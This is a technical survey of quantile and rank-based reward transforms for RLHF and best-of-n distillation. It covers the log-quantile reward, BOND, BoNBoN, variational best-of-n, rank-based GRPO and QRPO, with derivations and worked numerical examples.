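# Quantile and rank-based reward transforms in best-of-n distillation

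## Best-of-n sampling, its distillation and the quantile reward

Best-of-n distillation fine-tunes a language model so that one answer from it matches the best of n answers from the original model. It is a method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of development in which engineers train a model that already follows instructions so that people prefer its answers. A separate model scores the answers, and most RLHF methods train on those scores directly. Several best-of-n distillation methods first replace each score with its quantile, the share of the original model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that scores at least as high as three quarters of them gets 0.75, whatever its original score.

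### Scoring answers and keeping the best one

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer y and returns a single number, r(y). Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which human judges have marked the one they prefer, so that a higher number predicts a human preference. The policy is the language model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over the answers to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model used for comparison, and in most published runs it is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The formulas below omit the prompt because they hold for one prompt at a time.

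Best-of-n sampling needs only a reference policy and a reward model, with no further training. It draws n answers independently from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper on distilling the procedure, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trace it to work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues (2020). In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point to several studies in which best-of-n improved answers at least as much as reinforcement learning did for the same drift from the reference policy.

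The drawback is that compute at inference grows linearly with n. A service that runs best-of-16 generates and scores sixteen answers for each one the user reads. Running the sixteen in parallel shortens the wait, but throughput still falls by a factor of n, as Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. Distillation moves this extra compute into training. Once the policy has learned to imitate the best-of-n answer, each request again takes a single sample.

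Suppose eight reference answers to a prompt have the scores −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 7.0. Best-of-8 sampling returns the answer that scored 7.0. This answer is a reward outlier, meaning its score is far above the rest, and the reward model has quite possibly misjudged it. If a policy in training produces an answer that scores 1.0, that answer's estimated quantile is 6/8, or 0.75, because six of the eight reference answers score no higher.

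The eight answers here are reference samples, and their number, k, is separate from the n in best-of-n. An engineer can use a quantile estimated from eight samples to imitate best-of-4 or best-of-100. The true quantile, p(y), is the probability that a new reference sample scores no higher than y. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of it.

### The KL-penalised objective

Standard RLHF does not mention n at all. It looks for the policy π that maximises

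E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second penalizes moving away from the reference policy. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The penalty strength β sets how much the average reward must rise to offset a given increase in divergence. Developers include the penalty because a policy that drifts far tends to lose abilities it had before and to produce more answers that the reward model overrates.

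This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of π/π_opt and average it over π. The result is KL(π‖π_opt) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z. Multiplying by −β and rearranging turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_opt). Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π_opt.

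The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by an exponential function of the reward. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to other answers by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The size of the gaps between scores strongly affects this policy, while best-of-n sampling depends only on which score is highest.

### The distribution of the best-of-n answer

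Best-of-n also reweights the reference policy, and the new weights are easy to derive using the quantile. If no two answers share a score and each answer has negligible probability, rewards are effectively continuous. The quantile of a random reference answer is then uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of reference answers have quantiles below 0.1, for example.

Ordering answers by quantile is the same as ordering them by reward, so the best-of-n winner is the answer with the largest of n independent uniform numbers. All n numbers lie below some level t with probability t^n. The winner's quantile thus has the cumulative distribution t^n and, taking the derivative, the density n·t^(n−1), where the quantile of an ordinary reference answer has density 1. Selection depends on the score alone, so it changes the odds of all answers at a given quantile by the same factor. This gives

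π_BoN(y) = n · π_ref(y) · p(y)^(n−1).

Counting directly gives the same result. Any of the n draws can produce y, which contributes the factor n·π_ref(y), and the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, which has probability p(y)^(n−1).

The factor n·p(y)^(n−1) is the density ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy, or how many times likelier an answer is under best-of-n. Its maximum is n, reached only when p(y) = 1. If the candidate in the example has a true quantile of 0.75, the ratio is 1.69 at n = 4 and 1.07 at n = 8. At n = 16 it falls to 0.21, so best-of-16 returns this answer about a fifth as often as the reference policy would, even though best-of-4 returns it more often.

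The density n·t^(n−1) also gives the win rate and the divergence from the reference policy. The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n answer scores at least as high as a fresh reference answer, and it equals the winner's average quantile, n/(n+1). The divergence is the average of log n + (n−1)·log t over winners. Since log t averages −1/n over winners, the divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n. Neither quantity depends on the prompt or the reward model.

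| n | Win rate against the reference policy | KL from the reference policy | Density ratio at quantile 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.21 |

### Repeated answers and the correction factor

Language models do generate the same answer more than once, especially when answers are short, and the continuous formula can then fail badly. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a prompt with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only if all four draws are bad, so it returns the good one with probability 15/16. Since p(y) = 1 for the good answer, the continuous formula gives it an impossible probability of 4 · 1/2 · 1 = 2.

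Sessa and colleagues derive the exact form. Let p⁻(y) be the probability that a reference answer scores strictly lower than y, so that p(y) − p⁻(y) = π_ref(y), with some fixed rule to break ties between different answers. Suppose that y wins and that it first turns up at draw i. Three things must then have happened. The i − 1 earlier draws all scored strictly lower, with probability p⁻(y)^(i−1). Draw i produced y, with probability π_ref(y). The n − i later draws scored no higher than y, with probability p(y)^(n−i); they may include further copies of it. Adding up over i = 1, …, n and taking out the common factor gives

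π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · p(y)^(n−1) · C(y), with C(y) = 1 + s + s² + … + s^(n−1) and s = p⁻(y)/p(y).

C(y) is the correction factor for repeated answers. For the worst answer, s is 0 and C is 1, since it wins only if all n samples are that answer. For an answer so rare that p⁻ and p are almost equal, C is close to n, and the formula reduces to the continuous one. In the two-answer case with n = 4, the good answer has s = 1/2 and C = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 15/8. Multiplying by π_ref = 1/2 gives the correct probability, 15/16.

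This result appears in two other forms in the literature. Beirami and colleagues write it as p(y)^n − p⁻(y)^n. To prove it, they arrange the answers along the unit interval from worst to best, giving each a segment as wide as its probability. A reference draw is then a uniform point on the interval, and best-of-n returns the answer whose segment contains the largest of n points. Amini and colleagues instead sum over how many of the n draws are copies of y, which produces a binomial expression. Some algebra shows that all three forms are equal.

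Repetition also changes the divergence in the table above. Many earlier papers treated log n − (n−1)/n as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In the two-answer case, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when answers are long and varied. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is about 0.0005 for n = 16 and δ = one in a million. The formula should be safe for chat answers of a few hundred words, but not for yes-or-no questions, multiple choice or a reference policy that has nearly collapsed onto one reply.

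### The log-quantile as a reward

The two reweightings now stand next to each other. The KL-penalised objective multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β), up to a constant, and best-of-n multiplies it by p(y)^(n−1), again up to a constant. Since p^(n−1) is the same as exp((n−1)·log p), they coincide when

r(y) = log p(y) and β = 1/(n−1).

Best-of-n sampling is therefore the exact solution of an ordinary RLHF problem in which the logarithm of the quantile replaces the reward model's score. The normalizing constant Z is the average of p^(n−1) for a uniform p, which is 1/n, so dividing by it gives the factor of n in the best-of-n formula. The quantile enters distillation through the objective that best-of-n solves, without an assumption that ranks are a better training signal than scores.

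Broadly, a quantile reward is any function of p(y) that training uses in place of the raw score. The logarithm is the function that reproduces best-of-n. The candidate in the example has a raw reward of 1.0 and a log-quantile reward of log 0.75 = −0.29. The best possible answer has a log-quantile reward of 0, and all others have negative ones.

Because β = 1/(n−1), n sets the strength of the KL penalty as well as the number of samples. β is 1 for best-of-2, about 0.14 for best-of-8 and about 0.01 for best-of-100. As n falls towards 1, the penalty strengthens and the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. As n grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring answer. These values of β apply to the log-quantile reward and not to raw scores, whose units depend on the reward model. Amini and colleagues used β = 0.05 for a raw-reward baseline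 that they compared with n = 100, about five times the value that 1/(n−1) would give.

With repeated answers, the exact reward has a second term, log C(y)/(n−1), which lies between 0 and log n/(n−1). The upper bound is 0.69 at n = 2 and 0.18 at n = 16. In the continuous case, C(y) equals n for every answer, so the term is constant and doesn't affect training. Sessa and colleagues left it out of their runs after observing that it did not matter much. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) later gave theoretical support for this choice, at least in a simple case where d answers are equally likely and the reward is the log-quantile without the correction. For n of at least 4, the divergence between the resulting optimal policy and true best-of-n is n/(8(n−2)d²) plus smaller terms. With n = 10 and d = 100, that is about 0.000016.

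### Whether the raw reward could do the same job

If the raw score led to the same policy, the transform would be unnecessary. Balasundaram and Rameshwar settle when this happens for continuous rewards. The two policies are identical if and only if the raw rewards of reference answers follow one particular distribution,

P(r ≤ l) = exp((l − b)/(β(n−1))) for l up to a ceiling b.

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b + β(n−1)·log p(y), so the raw reward must already be a log-quantile, up to a shift and scale. Such rewards are at most b, with most answers close to b and an exponential tail of bad ones below. The eight scores in the example have nearly the opposite shape, with a cluster in the middle and one value far above the rest.

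The two policies still converge per token as answers get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend earlier work that treated tokens as independent by letting each token depend on a limited number of preceding tokens and the reward be a sum of local terms. If n grows as exp(mδ), where m is the answer length and δ is the permitted KL per token, the divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. This helps explain why best-of-n does so well against reinforcement learning, but it offers little guidance for choosing a reward in a real run. At δ = 0.01 and 2,000 tokens, n would be nearly half a billion. The divergence over the whole answer can also remain large even as the divergence per token goes to zero.

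At the values of n that people use, best-of-n is not guaranteed to approximate the optimal policy for the raw reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which adds a temperature to the selection step so that the highest score does not always win, states that the approximation does not hold in general for a fixed n. In the paper's illustration, the gap stays visible until n reaches about 50. A team that wants a KL-penalised run to behave like best-of-8 therefore has to change the reward, because tuning β on the raw score would produce that behaviour only by luck.

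### Three methods from mid-2024

Three groups worked this out independently in June and July 2024 and built training methods on it. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the policy and the best-of-n distribution, which determines whether they need a quantile for each answer. Forward KL, KL(π_BoN‖π), averages over best-of-n answers, so one can reduce it by drawing n answers from the reference model and fine-tuning on the best one, without computing quantiles. Backward KL, KL(π‖π_BoN), averages over the policy's own answers and requires the best-of-n probability of each, which depends on its quantile p(y).

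Inserting the continuous formula into the backward KL gives

KL(π‖π_BoN) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (n−1)·E_π[log p(y)] − log n.

Dividing by n − 1 and reversing the sign gives the KL-penalised objective above, with log p(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n−1), plus a constant that does not affect training. Minimising the backward KL is equivalent to running RLHF with the log-quantile as the reward, so existing reinforcement learning code needs only a new reward function.

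*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) introduces BoNBoN, a method that doesn't use the quantiles of individual answers. The paper starts from the observation that RLHF and best-of-n both reweight the reference policy by some non-decreasing function of the reward. For training, BoNBoN draws n answers per prompt, eight in the paper's experiments, and keeps the best and the worst. One part of the loss is plain fine-tuning on the best answer. The other part pushes the policy to raise the log-odds of the best answer against the worst above the reference policy's by a fixed amount, (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), which is about 18.15 for n = 8. Under best-of-n, the log-odds of two answers shift by n − 1 times the difference in their log-quantiles, and the sum in brackets is the average of that difference between the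 best and the worst of n draws. BoNBoN uses this known average, so it doesn't have to estimate a quantile for every answer.

Variational best-of-n, from Amini and colleagues at ETH Zürich, uses only the backward KL and minimises it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the discrete case, they prove that (n−1)·E_π[log p⁻(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref) is a lower bound on their objective, where p⁻(y) is the probability that a reference answer scores strictly lower than y. Training on this bound worked about as well as training on the exact expression. For the candidate at 1.0, the count is six of eight whether or not ties are included. Since n appears only as a weight in the objective, raising it from 8 to 100 requires no additional reference samples, but it increases the effect of any error in the estimated quantile.

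BOND, from Sessa and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of both directions of the KL divergence, called the Jeffreys divergence. Each update combines fine-tuning on best-of-n winners with a policy gradient that uses a quantile reward, estimated from 16 reference samples per prompt in the summarisation experiments. Google DeepMind used a less computationally demanding variant, J-BOND, to fine-tune its open-weight models Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B. J-BOND draws only two samples per prompt for comparison and replaces the log-quantile with a crude substitute, a fixed penalty of log 16 if the policy's answer scores below both samples and zero otherwise.

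## What is gained and lost when scores are replaced by ranks

BoNBoN, variational best-of-n and BOND all use the order of the rewards and ignore the distances between them. This helps if the distances mostly reflect quirks of the reward model, and hurts if they carry information about quality.

### Invariance and uniformity

Let m be any strictly increasing function, such as multiplication by ten or the exponential. Replacing the reward r with m(r) leaves every quantile unchanged. For any two answers y and z, r(z) ≤ r(y) holds exactly when m(r(z)) ≤ m(r(y)), so the same reference answers score no higher than y under both rewards. Their total probability, p(y), is therefore also the same. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove this in *InfAlign*, which studies how to train models that will later run with best-of-n or a similar procedure.

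The argument applies to each prompt separately, so m may differ between prompts. It also applies to quantiles estimated by counting. In the example, taking the exponential of the eight scores turns 7.0 into 1,097 and the candidate's 1.0 into 2.7, but the candidate still scores higher than six of the eight.

The other property is the one used earlier to derive the best-of-n formula: if rewards are continuous, the quantile p(y) of a reference answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt. To prove this, let F(t) be the probability that a reference answer scores at most t, so that p(y) = F(r(y)). Because rewards are continuous, F has no jumps, so for any u between 0 and 1 there is a largest score t at which F(t) = u. Then p(y) ≤ u exactly when r(y) ≤ t, which happens with probability F(t) = u, so p(y) is uniform. The reference policy's quantiles therefore have mean 0.5 and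 standard deviation 0.29 for every prompt and reward model. If answers can tie, these results are only approximate.

### A penalty strength that means the same on every prompt

Because quantiles are uniformly distributed under the reference policy, β has the same effect on every prompt. For a given n, the win rate and divergence of best-of-n are the same for every prompt and reward model, and Balashankar and colleagues extend this to any training reward Φ(p) that is a function of the quantile. The quantiles of the optimal policy's answers then have density proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β), so its win rate and divergence depend only on Φ and β. For example, if the reward is the plain quantile and β is 0.1, the optimal policy has a win rate of 0.90 and a divergence of 1.30 on every prompt.

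With raw rewards, how far the policy moves from the reference depends on the spread of the scores. If the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, reweighting by exp(r/β) raises their mean by σ²/β and leaves their spread unchanged, which gives a divergence of σ²/(2β²). With β = 1, a prompt with σ = 0.5 ends up with a divergence of 0.125 and a win rate of 64%, while a prompt with σ = 2 ends up with a divergence of 2 and a win rate of 92%. The divergence is sixteen times as large on the prompt with the wider scores, whether or not that prompt matters more. Switching to a reward model with scores ten times as large would also require a β ten times as large to get the same policy. The log-quantile reward at β = 1/7 gives the same divergence (1.20) and win rate (89%) as best-of-8 on both prompts and with either reward model.

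These figures describe the optimal policy, which no longer depends on the units of the score. A run that stops before reaching it can still make more progress on some prompts than on others.

Quantile rewards also give the normalising constant Z a known value. For raw rewards, Z is the average of exp(r/β) over reference answers, which rare high scores dominate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples if rewards were normal with standard deviation 1 and β were 0.1. With the plain quantile as the reward, Z equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, or about 2,200 at β = 0.1. Their method uses this value in a regression loss, so it can learn from one scored answer at a time, including answers from an existing dataset. Without a value for Z, methods usually compare two answers to the same prompt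 so that Z cancels.

### How much score distributions differ between prompts

These gains would be small if reward models already produced similar score distributions on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues checked this for a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness preferences. For each of 10 random test prompts, they drew 100 answers from the reference policy and plotted each answer's score against its rank. If the model were perfectly calibrated, by their definition, the points for every prompt would lie on the diagonal. For most prompts, the points fell well away from it, by an amount that varied with the prompt.

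A reward model whose scores fall far from the diagonal is not necessarily bad, because training on pairs doesn't encourage evenly spread scores. The variation between prompts is more informative. If every prompt had the same distorted shape, one fixed function of the score would correct them all without reference samples. Because the shapes differ, the correction has to be based on answers to each prompt. Ten prompts and one reward model are limited evidence for a general claim, but repeating the check on another reward model takes only 1,000 scored answers.

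### Comparison with subtracting the mean and dividing by the deviation

Many teams already normalise rewards prompt by prompt without using ranks. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

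Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change this z-score. Other increasing functions can change it and even reverse its sign. In the eight-answer example, the answer at 1.4 is above the mean. Exponentiating the scores raises the mean to 139 and puts the same answer, now at 4.1, far below it.

A single extreme score can distort the group mean even without any such function. The 7.0 raises the mean of the eight answers to 1.09, so the candidate at 1.0 falls just below average although it beats six of the eight. If its score were normalised against this group, training would make the candidate slightly less likely. Its quantile of 0.75, however, is well above the reference average of 0.5. *ODRPO* (2026) describes the same problem with noisy automated graders, where one wrong score can distort the mean and deviation for the whole group. To fix this,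 it splits the score into a series of thresholds, computes an advantage at each one and sums them.

Several papers use ranks directly in GRPO. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, with the rest evenly spaced between them. *RankBuffer* (2026) and *HumorGen* (2026) use the same even spacing on a scale from −1 to 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores, so the scores add nothing beyond the ranks.

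With larger groups, either approach can do badly. The table shows the results of both approaches on the eight-answer example and on an invented prompt with four good answers scoring around 1 and four bad ones scoring around 0. The small differences within each set of four are reward-model noise.

| Rank advantage | Score, original example | z-score | Score, good and bad answers | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
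| 2.00 | 7.0 | 2.35 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.43 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 0.86 | 0.9 | −0.07 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 0.29 | 0.6 | −0.19 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| −0.29 | 0.3 | −0.31 | 0.10 | −0.84 |
| −0.86 | 0.1 | −0.39 | 0.07 | −0.90 |
| −1.43 | −0.4 | −0.59 | 0.03 | −0.97 |
| −2.00 | −1.2 | −0.91 | 0.00 | −1.03 |

In the original example, the top answer's z-score is close to the maximum for a group of eight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives this maximum as (n−1)/√n for n answers, which is 2.47 here. With z-scores, the third- and fourth-best answers get negative advantages, while ranks give the top four answers positive ones.

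Z-scores preserve the proportions of the original scores for the good and bad answers, so the spread within each set is still a tenth of the gap between the sets. With ranks, the spread within each set grows to three quarters of the gap between the sets' averages. The worst good answer and the best bad one end up as close together as two good answers whose scores differ by 0.03.

Ranks suit prompts with long-tailed scores, and z-scores suit prompts where the answers fall into a few distinct groups. Histograms of the scores for each of a few dozen prompts should show which case is more common.

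### Results with rank-based advantages

Choi and colleagues used a rank-based method to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 then compared their outputs with those of standard GRPO at the same training step. The rank-based policy's win rates were mostly between 50% and 60%. For the 8B model, they ranged from 52% to 61% on summarisation and from 46% to 59% on chat. The rank-based policy also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

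Some of the speed in these results could come from larger steps, because the ranks produce larger advantages than the z-scores do. The paper proves that, for groups of G answers, its ranks multiply the expected squared size of the random part of the gradient by 4(G+1)/(3(G−1)), which is 1.71 for G = 8. It also connects the larger gradients to a faster rise in KL divergence. An optimizer that rescales its gradients would not fully remove the effect, because larger advantages also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence, or multiplying the z-scores by 1.31 when G = 8, would test the ranks more fairly.

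In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) held the reward model fixed and changed only whether GRPO received its scores or their ranks. On WritingBench, a benchmark of open-ended writing, replacing scores with ranks raised a 1.7B model's overall result from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with another. The gains are small but appear in all six writing domains for both reward models.

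Balashankar and colleagues found no clear difference between the plain quantile and a restricted form of GRPO. For both methods, they fixed the policy that generated the groups and used 100 answers per prompt, and the two reached similar win rates at a given divergence. One odd score affects a mean and standard deviation much less when they are computed from 100 answers than from eight, so ranks may help more in small groups.

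### The loss of magnitude and the amplification of noise

In the original example, moving from the answer scored 1.4 to the one scored 7.0 adds 1/8 to the estimated quantile, and so does moving from 0.3 to 0.6. Ignoring the size of the 7.0 is useful if it is a reward-model error, but if that answer really is much better than the others, the training signal loses the most important fact about the prompt. *HumorGen* originally kept z-scores because, it argued, the gaps between its jokes' ratings showed how strongly judges preferred one joke to another.

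In reward models trained on pairs under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other. The probability of preferring y to z is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))), so a gap of 3 means a 95% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 0.01 means 50.2%. Replacing scores with ranks treats all three preferences as certain. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) identifies the same weakness in training on preference pairs, where a pair with almost no reward gap can produce a larger update than a pair with a large gap. The paper weights each pair by its gap instead.

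The loss is greatest when all the answers to a prompt are nearly equal. Suppose a prompt's reference scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.01, so that an answer at the upper quartile scores 0.005 more than one at the lower quartile. With the raw reward and β = 1/7, the optimal policy raises the better answer's probability relative to the other's by 3.6%. Best-of-8 raises it by a factor of (0.75/0.25)^7, or 2,187. The best-of-8 policy's divergence from the reference policy is 1.20, compared with about 0.0002 under the raw reward, but its average score rises by less than 0.004. Because the best-of-8 divergence is the same on every prompt, β is easy to set, but the policy also moves just as far on prompts where it has little to gain.

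Ranks discard the size of the lead one answer has over another. A faithful distillation of best-of-8 sampling has to accept this, since best-of-8 also returns the top-scoring answer however small its lead. The loss does more harm when the scores are noisier. If two answers differ by 0.01 in true quality and each score has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, the scores put them in the wrong order 47% of the time.

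Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that such errors often don't average out over training, because the error is a fixed function of the answer and a policy can learn to exploit it. They tested four popular reward models on prompts with several equally good answers, counting two scores as equal if they differed by at most a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt. The models scored good answers above bad ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equally good answers equal scores in only 35% to 45%. Ranks would turn most of those spurious differences into differences in reward.

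Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise on nearly tied prompts. If the eight answers to the prompt with a range of 0.01 had evenly spaced scores, the best and worst would have z-scores of 1.43 and −1.43. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports this problem in image generation, where similar images get nearly identical scores, and calls the result an illusory advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division and only subtracted the mean when training on a Bradley–Terry style reward, and both the quality and the diversity of the answers improved.

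That result also raises a concern about ranks, because a rank transform has no equivalent step to remove. Choi and colleagues count the amplification of small but reliable differences as a benefit of their method. Their baseline was GRPO with division by the standard deviation left in, so their results don't show that ranks beat simple mean subtraction.

### Keeping part of the magnitude

The simplest safeguard is to keep the raw scores along with the ranks and skip prompts whose score spread is no larger than the reward model's noise. Viswanathan and colleagues offer a more refined version, in which they score each answer several times with a few of the reward model's units randomly switched off to get a rough estimate of the noise. They then group answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and give each group an integer reward according to its place in the order.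 This is still a rank reward, but nearly equal answers share a rank, and a prompt whose answers all fall into one group has no effect on the advantages.

In 24 comparisons with raw rewards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the grouped rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and never did worse by that margin. One grouped run failed, which lowered the average on a mathematics test from 51.6 to 33.4 for the reward model used in that run. Grouping added about 15% to training time. Because the baseline was the raw score, the experiment can't separate the gain from merging near-ties from the gain from using ranks.

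*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the score differences but shrinks the uncertain ones. It uses a small labelled dataset to estimate an interval for each answer's reward. It then compares the answers in pairs, multiplying the difference between the midpoints of two intervals by λ/(h₁ + h₂ + λ), where h₁ and h₂ are the half-widths and λ is a constant. The wider the intervals, the more the difference shrinks. When all intervals have zero width, the method becomes GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. On reasoning benchmarks, it improved on the best competing semi-supervised method by 5.2% on familiar tasks and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones. Grouping is easier for a team that has no labelled answers.

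### Invariance does not repair a wrong order

Converting scores to quantiles removes any distortion of the scale by a strictly increasing function, but it doesn't correct errors in ordering. If the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, the bad answer also gets the higher reward under every quantile transform. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One leading reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. Using ranks would remove the large, meaningless gap between Djokovic and Farah, but Sock would still get a higher reward than Farah.

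Whether ranks make such errors more or less harmful depends on their size. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) examined the 433 pairs that a Bradley–Terry reward model put in the wrong order on a standard test. The average margin was 3.8, and some were as large as 20. An error of 20 would dominate training on raw scores, and ranks limit its influence. But ranks also give an error of 0.01 far more influence than raw scores would. Ranks are therefore a poor choice for a reward model if most of its errors are small, even if its overall accuracy is high.

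Improving the order of the answers can bring much larger gains than replacing scores with ranks. Niu and colleagues also trained a reward model that reads several answers together and outputs their order. It raised the WritingBench result to 81.33, 6.62 points above the best result from ranking an existing reward model's scores. Moving from scores to ranks had added at most 1.59 points. The new reward model also had different training data, partly ranked by a stronger language model, so reading answers together may not explain the whole improvement.

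## Choosing the function applied to the quantile

A team that uses ranks must still choose a function Φ to apply to the quantile. Every increasing Φ keeps the answers in the same order, but the choice of Φ changes the gaps between the scores of good, middling and bad answers. These gaps determine which answers the trained policy favours and how strongly it suppresses the rest.

For an answer at quantile u, the density ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy is

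exp(Φ(u)/β)/Z, where Z = ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(t)/β) dt.

Z depends only on Φ and β because the reference policy's quantiles are uniform. The table lists the most important functions in the literature. Matrenok and colleagues give the constants for all of them except the exponential, whose integral has no elementary form but is quick to compute numerically.

| Φ(u) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Normalising constant Z |
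|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, u | 0 | 1 | β(e^(1/β) − 1) |
| Logarithm, log u | none | 0 | β/(1 + β) |
| Exponential, e^(tu) with t > 0 | 1 | e^t | numerical |
| Inverse normal distribution function | none | none | e^(1/(2β²)) |

### What each function makes the policy do

The function's bounds limit the density ratio. With the identity, the ratio is smallest for the worst answer and largest for the best, but it is never zero or infinite. At β = 0.1, it runs from about 0.0005 to 10. With the logarithm, the ratio also has a finite maximum, 1 + 1/β, which is the n of the best-of-n policy it reproduces. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the ratio falls to zero at the lowest quantile.

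For positive t, the exponential e^(tu) stretches the top of the scale. When t is close to zero, it behaves like the identity, because e^(tu) is nearly 1 + tu. At t = 10, an answer at quantile 0.9 gets a reward of 8,103 and one at quantile 1 gets 22,026, while everything below the median gets less than 150, so replacing a poor answer with a middling one adds almost nothing to the reward. For negative t, the function is −e^(tu), which is steep at the bottom and nearly flat at the top.

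The inverse normal distribution function maps a quantile to the value at that quantile of a standard normal distribution, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. The optimal policy is then the same as if the raw rewards were normal with standard deviation 1 on every prompt, and its divergence is 1/(2β²). The density ratio has no upper bound. At β = 0.62 the divergence is 1.30, and the ratio is about 12 at quantile 0.99 and 40 at quantile 0.999. The win rate is 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the identity at the same divergence.

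Applying the inverse distribution function of any target distribution to the quantile gives the reference policy's rewards that distribution. The only condition is that Z must be finite. An upper bound on Φ guarantees this, but some unbounded functions, including the inverse normal distribution function, also keep Z finite. The function −log(1 − u), which gives exponentially distributed rewards, does not when β is 1 or less. The integral defining Z then diverges, and the objective has no optimal policy.

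### Fitting single answers by regression

A known Z matters most to methods that fit the optimal policy directly. Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and rearranging gives, for every answer y,

β · log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) = Φ(p(y)) − β · log Z.

Everything on the right is available once an engineer has estimated the quantile. QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, treats the right-hand side as a target and trains the policy π to match it, minimising the average of

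[Φ(p(y)) − β · log Z − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]².

In the standard version, Φ is the identity. For β of 0.1 or less, the −1 in the constant is negligible, and β · log Z is approximately 1 + β · log β.

Methods that cancel Z by comparing two answers set a target only for the difference between the answers' log-ratios. Training can then lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worse one falls further, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has scored. QRPO instead sets a target for each answer's log-ratio.

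Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and the first updates raise an answer's probability only if its quantile exceeds β · log Z. This threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. The candidate in the running example has a quantile of 0.75, just below the threshold at β = 0.1. Its target density ratio is 0.82, so QRPO makes it slightly less likely even though it beats three quarters of the reference answers. At the same β, an answer at quantile 1 has a target ratio of 10.

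This threshold explains why training can make the training answers less likely, which could otherwise look like a bug. When those answers come from the reference policy, most lie below the threshold, and their average target log-ratio at β = 0.1 is 5 − 7.70 = −2.70. Matrenok and colleagues saw the overall probability of such answers fall at every β they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1. They also tracked preferred and rejected answers from a dataset where the average quantiles were about 0.91 and 0.45. At β = 0.1 the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at β of 0.01 and below, where 0.91 is under the threshold, both became less likely.

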